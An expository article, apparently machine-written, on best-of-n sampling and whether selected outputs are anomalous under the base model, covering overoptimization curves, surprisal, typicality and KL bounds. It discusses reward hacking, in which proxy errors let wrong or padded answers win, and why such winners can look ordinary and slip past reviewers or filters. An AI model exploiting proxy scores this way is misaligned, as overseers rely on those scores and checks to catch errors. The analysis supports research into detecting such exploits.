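# How Anomalous Best-of-n Selected Outputs Are Under the Base Model

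## Best-of-n selection and two expectations about its outputs

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Developers use it when a model answers users and also, as Huang, Block and colleagues note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), throughout the later training of leading models.

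The scores are imperfect, so an answer is sometimes selected because of a scoring error. A reviewer or automatic filter that looks for strange text will miss such an answer if it looks ordinary. It therefore matters how unusual the selected answers are for the model that wrote them, and there are two opposite hunches about this.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because the draws are random, running the same prompt twice usually gives two different answers. Best-of-n uses this variety by drawing n answers independently from one model, the base model (many papers say "reference model"),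 and returning the one with the highest score.

The score is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as how helpful an answer is or whether a proof is right. It often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. For code, the score may come from unit tests, and for mathematics, from a program that compares the final answer with a key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-n selection as reranking, since the reward model only sorts finished answers and doesn't change the language model.

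Suppose someone asks how many days March, April and May have together, and the model writes four answers, to which a reward model gives these (invented) scores:

| Answer | Proxy score |
|---|---|
| "92." | 0.6 |
| "March has 31 days, April has 30 and May has 31, which makes 92." | 1.4 |
| "Three months, so about 90 days." | −0.2 |
| "There are 93 days in all." | 0.1 |

Best-of-4 keeps the second answer, which is correct and clear. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all or adding ten to each would not change which answer is kept.

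### The rise-and-fall curve

With a perfect score, more candidates could only help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens with an imperfect one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The answers came from GPT-3 models that the researchers had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. For each n, they picked the answer with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score.

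The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. The team fitted the gold score with a short formula,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. (Gao and colleagues computed the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami et al., in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy*, showed to be only an upper bound.) The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it on a run up to n = 60,000, where it held up. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger base model, on the other hand, made surprisingly little difference to the overoptimization: with 6 billion parameters in place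 of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score, though the increase would be smaller than the proxy indicated. Such noise can't explain why the gold score falls, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that a reward model can be accurate on the base model's typical outputs but wrong about those that selection typically returns.

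The wrong answers that win selection need not be as strange as that explanation suggests. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are wrong, with scores averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Near a score of 1, right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, but near a score of 4, wrong answers outnumber right ones by about six to one. Best-of-2 therefore raises the share of right answers from 50% to about 59%, but at n = 64 most winners are wrong. They win because wrong answers' scores vary more, and nothing in this example requires them to read oddly. Gao's curve also plots scores, and its falling gold score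 could reflect either gibberish or fluent padding.

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds the same pattern elsewhere. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rise and then drop as n grew. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that search with a reward model often gets worse with more computation, and Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, found reversals on some robot-control tasks. The peak also depends on the quality of the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data.

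Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly broad conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Quality may therefore rise and then fall, but it may also improve throughout, decline throughout, or fall and then recover.

The robot study, from November 2026, gives mixed evidence. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. Khattar and colleagues had such a model propose up to 75 short movement sequences at each decision, and a physics simulator, the verifier, predicted where each would lead and scored it for safety and progress. They then deliberately added errors to the verifier. In one task, handing over a soda can, with noise in the predicted object positions, completion fell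 from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. But each setting had only ten runs, and the team picked out the striking cases after seeing the results. Across all 60 simulated task cases and all three types of error, safe completion still rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. A perfect verifier raised it to 49.8%, so on average the errors reduced the gain but did not reverse it.

The study also counts "missed unsafe choices", selected movements that broke a safety rule although the verifier had predicted no violation. Under position noise, the team took a fixed set of decisions, kept only the candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe, and chose the one with the best progress score. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates per decision to 161 with 75. No filter built on the verifier's predictions could have removed these movements, because it had predicted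 all of them to be safe. They would not have looked safe to every checker, though, since the same simulator without the added errors detected every violation.

### Bizarre winners or ordinary ones

One expectation is that strong optimization drives outputs to extremes, so the winners should be bizarre. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the design of advanced AI agents, argues that the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at a "weird extreme" of what is possible. In its best-known example, Bill Hibbard made an early proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the way to get the most smiles is to fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The argument draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. For a chatbot, the winner would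 be an answer that takes length, flattery or some accidental trigger of the reward model as far as possible.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related point using a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is almost surely safe, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible for a flawed criterion might end up choosing among only bad apples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions, as a motive for limiting optimization, the intuition that discovering a way to cheat the reward takes more optimization pressure than discovering the behaviour the designers wanted. If that is right, exploits should be rarer than honest good answers.

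The other expectation is that the winners should look like what the model ordinarily writes, because the base model wrote each one unaided and the scoring changed none of the words. This idea has a history in AI safety. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the single best action conceivable. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented it as an error-tolerant alternative to maximizing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the idea to language models by training a model on human text, sampling from it several times, and returning the top output. With one sample, the result is exactly as ordinary as the model's usual output, but the post concedes that with many samples, the result becomes less likely under the base distribution and possibly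 more dangerous.

People who hold the second view can also cite a common assumption. *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) states it as the idea that text that is probable under a well-calibrated model of human writing should be more human-like. Under this assumption, a winner that is reasonably probable under the base model should read like something a person might have written.

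The two expectations assume different kinds of search. Molecular smiley faces result from a search through everything possible. Best-of-512 chooses among only 512 texts, so an answer that the model writes once in a billion tries will almost never be among them, whatever its score would have been. How much this limit prevents exploits depends on how rare they are, which can't be determined in advance from either argument.

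### Selected, anomalous, conspicuous, exploiting

It is easy to slide from "this answer won" to "this answer is unusual" to "this answer cheated". Each step can fail.

A selected output is the one that best-of-n keeps. The selected answer about March, April and May had nothing wrong with it. It scored high because it was right and showed its working.

An output is anomalous if it is rare among the base model's own samples by some stated test. The test has to be named because every winner is rare when judged by its score. If no two answers tie, the winner's score beats, on average, a share n/(n + 1) of everything the base model would write for that prompt. For n = 4, 64 and 512, the values used in later sections, the shares are 80%, 98.5% and 99.8%. The best of 512 therefore always has an unusually high score, but it may or may not be unusual in other ways, such as its probability, length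 or style. An answer can also be anomalous without exploiting anything. A model would seldom answer the calendar question with "Ninety-two, like the atomic number of uranium", but that answer is correct, and a high score for it would not be an error.

Most readers would notice the uranium, so the answer is conspicuous, meaning that a given observer who sees only that output finds it odd. An output can easily be rare without being conspicuous. For example, a three-sentence answer is anomalous in length if the model nearly always writes one sentence, but a reader who sees only that answer has nothing to compare it with.

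An exploiting output is a selected output whose high score comes from an error in the proxy. Suppose a fifth candidate had counted month by month, given April 31 days, and confidently concluded that the total is 93. A reward model that credits visible working without checking the calendar might score it at 1.7, above the correct answer's 1.4, and best-of-5 would return it. If the base model makes this mistake in one answer out of twenty, the selected output is hardly anomalous under the base model, and a reader who does not count the days could easily miss the error. Other exploits are obvious. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists both kinds, with examples including wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repetitions of rare tokens that trigger quirks left over from the reward model's training.

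Whether an output is anomalous depends on the base model, a term used in two ways. In everyday usage it often means a raw pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the calendar question, such a model may well continue with four more quiz questions. A user would find that odd, but it is common for this model and so not anomalous. The same output would be rare from an instruction-tuned model, which has been further trained to answer requests. In research on best-of-n, the base model is whichever model generates the candidates, usually a tuned one. Gao and colleagues sampled from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, Aouad and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and Khalaf and colleagues describe the reference model as typically fine-tuned. In most of these experiments, therefore, an "ordinary" output is one that is ordinary for a model that already writes like an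 assistant.

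## The probability of an output under the base model

The most direct test of whether a selected answer is unusual is to look up its probability under the base model. This takes little extra compute, since the software already computes the token probabilities during sampling. The probability is easy to misread, however, because an answer's length affects it more than the content does, and because it can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low.

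### From token probabilities to surprisal

Suppose the base model answers the calendar question with "There are 92." The text has four tokens, counting the full stop, and the model then produces a fifth, invisible token that ends the answer. The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Probability given the text so far | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| There | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| are | 0.90 | 0.11 |
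| 92 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (end of answer) | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.0432, so the model writes exactly this answer about once in 23 tries. The surprisal of an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, here 3.14 nats. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, it is also the total of the last column:

$$s(y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

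where x is the prompt, y the answer, T its number of tokens and y_t its t-th token. Dividing by five gives a per-token surprisal of 0.63 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the per-token surprisal, here 1.87, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.87 equally likely tokens.

If the model gives "93" a probability of 0.05 at the third step and everything else stays the same, the wrong answer "There are 93." has a surprisal of 5.63 nats, only 2.5 more than the right one. A correct but wordier answer could easily exceed that, because every extra token adds some surprisal. Raw surprisal therefore mostly tracks length. At one nat per token, a 300-token answer has 300 nats and a 600-token answer has 600, so a proxy that favours long answers will select improbable ones even if every sentence in them is ordinary. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling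 Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) also found that their model gave shorter outputs higher probability.

Per-token surprisal removes most of the length effect, but it also dilutes oddities confined to a few tokens. Five tokens at 12 nats each, in a 300-token answer that otherwise averages one nat per token, raise the average only from 1.00 to 1.18. It is better to compare an answer's total surprisal with that of other base-model samples of about the same length.

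The probabilities must also come from the distribution that produced the candidates, and sampling software often alters the model's raw probabilities. A temperature setting T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9. Every other token has probability zero and infinite surprisal. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, found that this cut-off would exclude about 8% of the tokens that human writers chose, averaged over five open models. They also warn that default settings in the generation software can exclude tokens that the user's chosen parameter would keep.

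The prompt, including any hidden instructions, has to match as well. "92." is a likely reply to the calendar question but a very unlikely reply to "Good morning".

### Answers that are too probable

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 runs. Most runs contain around ten tails. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, so together they are far more common.

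Long texts behave in much the same way. A model's entropy for a prompt is the average surprisal of its own samples for that prompt, and a typical answer has a surprisal near this average. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, estimated this entropy by averaging the surprisals of 100 samples per prompt. They point out that the formal theory of typical sets makes assumptions about the random process that language models do not satisfy. How tightly a model's answers cluster around the average should therefore be measured for each prompt.

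Suppose 300-token answers to some prompt have an average total surprisal of 300 nats, with a standard deviation of 20, and one candidate of the same length that keeps repeating a sentence has a total of 120. Its per-token surprisal is 0.4 nats and its perplexity is about 1.5, compared with 2.7 for an average answer. This makes it e^180, or roughly 10^78, times as probable as an average answer. A filter that flags only improbable text would rank it as the least anomalous candidate in the batch, while a test that measures distance from the average in both directions would place it nine standard deviations below the average.

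Surprisal need not follow a bell curve, under which an answer nine standard deviations below the average would be practically impossible. The mean and standard deviation alone guarantee only that no more than one answer in 82 lies that far below the average. If the model falls into such a repetitive loop once in 500 answers, 64% of batches of 512 will contain at least one, and best-of-n will return it if the proxy happens to reward repetition. Counting how often such answers occur in real samples is therefore a better way to estimate their rarity than converting standard deviations into odds.

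A typical surprisal doesn't guarantee ordinary text either. An answer with 200 repetitive tokens at 0.2 nats each and 100 tokens of gibberish at 2.6 nats each also totals 300 nats.

### Human ratings and the likelihood trap

Text generators of the late 2010s often searched for the most probable output, on the theory that a model of human writing should assign high probability to good writing. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences with a wide range of probabilities, which a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had generated as continuations of short prompts. Ratings rose with probability up to a log probability of about −58 and then fell, a reversal the researchers called the likelihood trap.

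In one of their examples, the prompt is the start of a complaint about a company's phone menu. A continuation with a surprisal of 229 nats broke down into random names and characters, one with 86 nats was sensible, and one with only 23 nats finished the sentence and then repeated the prompt. The outputs in their experiments were 30 tokens long, so the turning point is at about 1.9 nats per token. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were more probable than that, so a batch of 512 would contain fewer than three on average.

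Two years later, Meister and colleagues proposed an explanation. They argued that text seems human when its surprisal is near the entropy, meaning it carries about as much information as people expect. They generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, using several generation methods, and had five people rate each of more than 3,000 examples. Texts within one standard deviation of the model's entropy received higher ratings on average than texts outside that range. Most of the poorly rated texts had much lower surprisal, even after dividing by length.

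These results have limited relevance to best-of-n. The worst texts came largely from methods that search for high probability, whereas best-of-n draws samples and then selects the one with the highest proxy score. It therefore favors overly probable text only if the proxy gives such text higher scores. The models tested were also small and old by current standards.

Newer work has found the opposite problem in fiction, where models write too predictably. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) gave 28 models the openings of published short stories and compared the author's next sentence with the model's own. Each model scored both versions itself, at temperature 1, without nucleus sampling and at equal length. The human sentences had two to four times the per-token surprisal of the model's. Instruction tuning usually widened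 the gap. For Gemma-3-4B, the median ratio on *New Yorker* stories rose from 2.2 to 3.9, though for Llama 3.1 and Mistral it barely changed. Some gap is expected because the models scored their own samples, so Sui treats the ratios as descriptive. Even so, a sentence good enough for the *New Yorker* would be anomalous by this measure among the model's candidates.

Surprisal is only weakly related to quality within this material. Sui scored the continuations with a reward model trained on experts' preferences and found that the scores had an average rank correlation with surprisal of 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for model-written ones. In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, quality peaked at high surprisal and then declined. The peak was about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for model-written text and about 2 for human text. The curvature explained less than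 1% of the variation in quality.

Garcés Arias and colleagues measured quality and detectability separately in a much larger collection, 1.86 million texts from six open models with 59 sampling settings. They trained simple classifiers to tell machine text from human text using only two numbers, the average log probability under a separate model and the variety of short word sequences. The classifiers reached an average AUC of about 0.97, meaning that given a random human text and a random machine text, they would rank the machine text as more machine-like about 97% of the time. But across 300 texts rated by humans for quality, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.097 with the classifier's estimates, which was not statistically significant. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text, was the easiest method to detect and the lowest rated, at 2.0 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for human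 writing.

Detectors of this kind compare a text with human writing. A selected output could be clearly machine-written and still be ordinary for the base model, so a detector's result can't show whether selection picked an anomalous output.

### Does a higher reward cost probability?

If high reward and high base-model probability pull against each other, then selecting for reward should push outputs toward the improbable. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, first released as *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, derive such a conflict for models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. In the ideal case, this training turns the original model p into

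$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where r is the reward, β sets how strongly training holds the new model close to p, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log q(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

Now draw N answers from q and average both sides. The average of log q approaches minus the entropy of q, written H(q). By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that it misses by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log q. For a large collection of answers, then,

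$$\text{average } \log p + \frac{\text{average } r}{\beta} \approx \log Z - H(q).$$

The right-hand side is constant, so if one large collection has a higher average reward than another, it must have a lower average log probability under the original model, by one nat for every β of extra reward.

Tan and colleagues tested the prediction on a version of Llama 2 7B trained for helpfulness. They generated 50,000 texts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature and then resampled them into large collections. The correlation between reward and log probability was 0.38 across individual texts but −0.93 across the collections' averages. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which the trend within groups is the opposite of the trend between them. Averaging independent draws from a single distribution can't reverse a correlation, so the −0.93 must come largely from differences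 between the sampling settings. Settings with higher temperatures gave less probable text with higher rewards. The negative correlation does not mean that the better of two answers to the same prompt is usually the less probable one.

Best-of-n does not produce Tan's distribution q, but its own distribution has a similar form. *BOND* (2024), on training models to imitate best-of-n, derives it exactly. If no two answers tie, the probability that best-of-n returns y is

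$$p_n(y) = p(y)\, n\, F(y)^{n-1},$$

where F(y) is the share of base-model answers that score below y. The reason is that any of the n draws could be y, and the other n − 1 must all score lower. In logarithms,

$$\log p_n(y) = \log p(y) + (n-1)\log F(y) + \log n.$$

The term (n − 1) log F(y) replaces r(y)/β, so Tan's argument still applies with rank instead of reward. In a large collection of winners at a fixed n, average log probability trades off against this function of rank. It does not generally trade off linearly with the proxy score, because best-of-n uses the score only to order outputs.

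The carried-over version also doesn't predict what happens as n grows. The average of the rank term is always −(n − 1)/n, whatever the proxy rewards, while the entropy of the winners changes with n in a way that depends on the proxy. (The average surprisal of the winners is this entropy plus the KL divergence, which the next section takes up.)

Best-of-n can raise or lower the average surprisal of outputs under the base model, depending on which outputs the proxy scores higher. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its average surprisal is 0.33 nats. If the proxy scores the common answer higher, best-of-4 returns it almost always and average surprisal falls to 0.11 nats. If the proxy scores the rare answer higher, best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time and average surprisal rises to 0.86 nats.

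Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), is closer to Tan's setting than ordinary best-of-n. A smaller λ favours the top scorer more strongly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows with λ held fixed, the output distribution approaches an exponentially tilted one of the same form as q. The KL divergence between the two is at most log(1 + C²/n), where C is the standard deviation of e^(r/λ) divided by its mean. Tan's trade-off should therefore hold approximately for soft best-of-n when n is large. As λ goes to zero, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n, but C grows and the guarantee weakens.

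### Measured surprisal of selected outputs

A plot of the winners' base-model surprisal against n would settle the matter directly. A limited search of the work on regularized best-of-n, where such a plot is most likely to appear, found none, so the conclusions here rely on theory and indirect evidence.

The formula for p_n implies that selection raises average surprisal if candidates with higher proxy scores tend to be more surprising, and lowers it if they tend to be less surprising. If score and surprisal are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the winner's expected surprisal shifts by ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, measured in standard deviations of surprisal. That maximum is 1.03 for n = 4, 2.34 for n = 64 and 3.04 for n = 512. Sui's correlation of 0.11 for model-written fiction would put the best of 512 about a third of a standard deviation above average. In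 the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 20 nats, that adds about 7 nats to 300, too little to notice in a single answer. The estimate is rough because Sui's correlation pools continuations of many different stories, whereas best-of-n compares answers to one prompt.

Ichihara and colleagues report a weak relationship in the other direction for chat-style prompts, where answers with higher probability under their base model, a tuned Mistral 7B, tended to get higher reward scores. Selection there should therefore lower surprisal a little. Neither result suggests that selected outputs are usually improbable, though an average could hide a few extreme cases.

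One version of regularized best-of-n subtracts a multiple of each candidate's surprisal from its proxy score before choosing. This penalty should help if bad winners are less probable than good ones. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reported only a marginal improvement over plain best-of-n. Ichihara and colleagues compared the two methods with 128 candidates per prompt, using five proxies on three sets of prompts and a separate reward model as judge. The surprisal penalty never beat plain best-of-n in the 15 comparisons. Its win rate was between 47% and 50% in most of them but fell as low as 14%. A simpler rule that penalized short answers did better, winning between 49.9% and 54.8% of the time.

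This is weak evidence that bad winners have ordinary surprisal. A surprisal penalty also favours short answers, so it may have discarded good long ones along with any strange ones. For one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues also report an average surprisal of 1,854 nats over 128 answers of at most 256 tokens each. That is more than 7 nats per token, which is implausibly high for text sampled from the same model with nucleus sampling at 0.9. If an error in the calculation also affected the penalty, it could explain part of the penalty's poor results. The two papers share several authors and a base model, so they are not independent tests.

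### Probability depends on what counts as the same answer

Jinnai and colleagues give a more basic reason to distrust surprisal. "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." mean the same thing, but to the model they are different strings with separate probabilities. When the team placed answers in a space that puts similar meanings close together, an answer's distance from the centre had a correlation of less than 0.1 with its log probability. (A later section covers learned representations of this kind.)

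In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) turn this worry into a general argument. For a continuous quantity, probability density is the probability in a small interval divided by the interval's length, which depends on the units. Suppose the fuel consumption of a group of cars is spread evenly between 4 and 20 litres per 100 kilometres. The density is the same for every car, so none is more unusual than another. If the same figures are converted into kilometres per litre, the density at the least economical end is 25 times that at the most economical end. The change of units alone makes the most economical cars look like outliers.

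In general, if f recodes a quantity x reversibly, the new density is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

with a determinant in place of the derivative when there are several dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable recoding can give the points almost any pattern of densities, including one in which every point has the same density. With two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Tests based on typicality fail in the same way, since they also use the density. If being an outlier is a fact about the car and not about the units, then a perfect density model is not enough to find the outliers.

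The proof does not apply directly to text, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. Strings are discrete, and renaming them does not change their probabilities. But the choice of which strings to count as one outcome introduces the same arbitrariness. Suppose the model gives the correct total of 92 in a hundred different wordings, each with a probability of 0.9%, and always words the wrong total of 93 in the same way, with a probability of 2%. The wrong answer is more than twice as probable as any single wording of the right one, but the right answer is 45 times as probable as the wrong one when all its wordings are counted together.

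The best reply is to compare two distributions instead of using one. A density ratio divides a point's density under the normal source by its density under a background distribution that describes what anomalies would look like. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh themselves recommend such ratios, but note that someone still has to choose the background distribution.

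For best-of-n, an obvious choice is the ratio of an answer's probability among winners to its probability under the base model. By the formula from *BOND*, this ratio is nF(y)^(n−1), which depends only on how the answer's proxy score ranks. It can therefore identify high-scoring answers, but not whether they deserve their scores. A ratio that could detect padding would need a background model of padded answers, and it might still miss an arithmetic mistake.

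## KL divergence and the shift of the whole distribution

The ratio nF(y)^(n−1) compares how often best-of-n returns an answer with how often the base model writes it. The average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far selection shifts a model's whole output distribution. For long answers, the KL divergence depends only on n, so researchers can calculate it without examining the text. For the same reason, it can't show what kind of text the selection favours.

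### From the ratio to the formula

Suppose no two answers have the same score. With n = 64, the highest-scoring answer the model could give becomes 64 times as likely. An answer that outscores 90% of the base model's answers becomes about twelve times less likely, because one of the other candidates will usually beat it. Only the top 6.4% of answers become more likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same ratio of new to old probability to compare best-of-n with the exponentially tilted distribution that reinforcement learning aims for.

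Because the ratio depends only on rank, averaging its logarithm requires only the distribution of the winner's rank. The rank of a single base-model answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks, U, falls below u with probability u^n, which makes U^n equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1, so log U averages −1/n. At rank U, the logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log U, and its average is therefore

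$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL (nats) | Top share with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 512 | 6.24 | 1.00 | 5.24 | 0.53% |

The last column converts each KL divergence from nats into an equivalent top share of answers, q. Beirami et al. show that sampling until an answer scores in the top share q gives a KL divergence of log(1/q). A quantilizer also does this. Best-of-64 has the same KL divergence from the base model as a random draw from the top 4.2% of answers.

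The divergence grows slowly with n. Once n is large, each doubling adds roughly 0.7 nats. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 candidates, which gives a divergence of only about 10 nats.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumes that every single answer is very rare. If the model often repeats itself, several of the n draws may be the same text, and the ratio needs correcting. An answer y wins when all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

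$$p_n(y) = \left(F(y) + p(y)\right)^n - F(y)^n.$$

When p(y) is tiny, this is almost exactly nF(y)^(n−1)p(y), as before. When p(y) is larger, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n overstates the KL divergence. If all possible answers are ordered by score from 0 to 1, each takes up a slice as wide as its probability. In the derivation, the ratio rises within each slice, as if some copies of the same text scored higher than others. But all copies share one ratio, the average over the slice, and this averaging can only lower the divergence. Beirami et al. use this to prove that the formula is an upper bound for every model, prompt and n.

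Their simplest example has two outcomes. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the score prefers "yes". Best-of-n returns "no" only if all n candidates say "no", which has probability 2^(−n). The exact divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log 2 - h(2^{-n}),$$

where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is the entropy of a two-way choice. At n = 4 this gives 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. At n = 64 it gives 0.69, compared with 3.17. The true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of "yes", while the formula grows without limit.

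Pass/fail checkers such as unit tests behave in the same way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the KL divergence is at least the divergence between two pass rates, the base model's rate α and the winners' rate η:

$$\mathrm{KL} \ge \eta\log\frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}.$$

If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the two sides are equal. For a model that passes 20% of the time, the divergence then never exceeds log 5, or 1.61 nats, however many candidates the model writes. At any n, the winners that pass are a random sample of the base model's passing answers, so wrong programs make up the same share of the passing winners as of all the passing programs the model writes.

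For most long answers, the correction is negligible. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 512, the error stays below 0.01 nats if no answer is more likely than one in 60 million, and a typical 300-token answer is far less likely than that. The error can be larger for short factual answers. When Beirami et al. asked Gemma 2, a tuned 9-billion-parameter model, for the capital of France, the formula already clearly overestimated the KL divergence with about 20 candidates.

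### Estimating the true divergence

To get a better figure, Beirami et al. propose an estimator that needs only n and the winner's probability under the base model, ε. It does not use the scores or the other candidates:

$$\hat d = m\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right) + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{\varepsilon},$$

where m = (1 − ε)^n is the chance that n draws all miss an answer of probability ε.

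The estimator treats the winner as the highest-scoring answer the model could give. Its first term covers batches that miss this answer, and its second covers batches that contain it.

The answer "There are 92." had a probability of 0.0432, or a surprisal of 3.14 nats. If it wins among 64 candidates, the estimate is 2.92 nats, a little below the formula's 3.17. If it wins among 512, the estimate is 3.14 nats instead of 5.24. This equals the answer's surprisal because nearly every batch of 512 contains the answer, and selection can't raise its probability above one. For a winner with a surprisal of 300 nats, the estimate and the formula agree to any practical precision.

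If ε is taken from the highest-scoring possible answer, the expression is a proven upper bound on the true divergence. In practice nobody knows which answer that is, so the estimator uses the answer selected from the batch. Beirami et al. conjecture that the result is still an upper bound on average, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases. A single estimate can be far off when one likely, high-scoring answer appears in some batches and not in others, so averaging over several batches is better.

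### Softer selection

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed soft best-of-n, the randomized selection rule in which a smaller λ favours the top scorer more strongly. They put all scores on a common scale by replacing each with its rank between 0 and 1, and proved that

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

With 64 candidates and λ = 0.5, the bound is 1.90 nats. As λ shrinks and the choice approaches ordinary best-of-n, the bound rises to log n, or 4.16 nats, almost one nat above the tighter bound from Beirami et al. In that limit, the gap between log n and the true divergence is therefore at least (n − 1)/n, so the vanishing gap reported for a toy calculation in an appendix can't be right.

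The divergence from the base model is the same for a perfect score as for a useless one. Aminian and colleagues therefore also bounded a divergence more relevant to exploits, the one between selecting by true quality and selecting by the proxy. This bound is zero if the proxy makes no errors, and it grows with the size of the errors and the strength of selection. It grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so it gives no guarantee for ordinary best-of-n.

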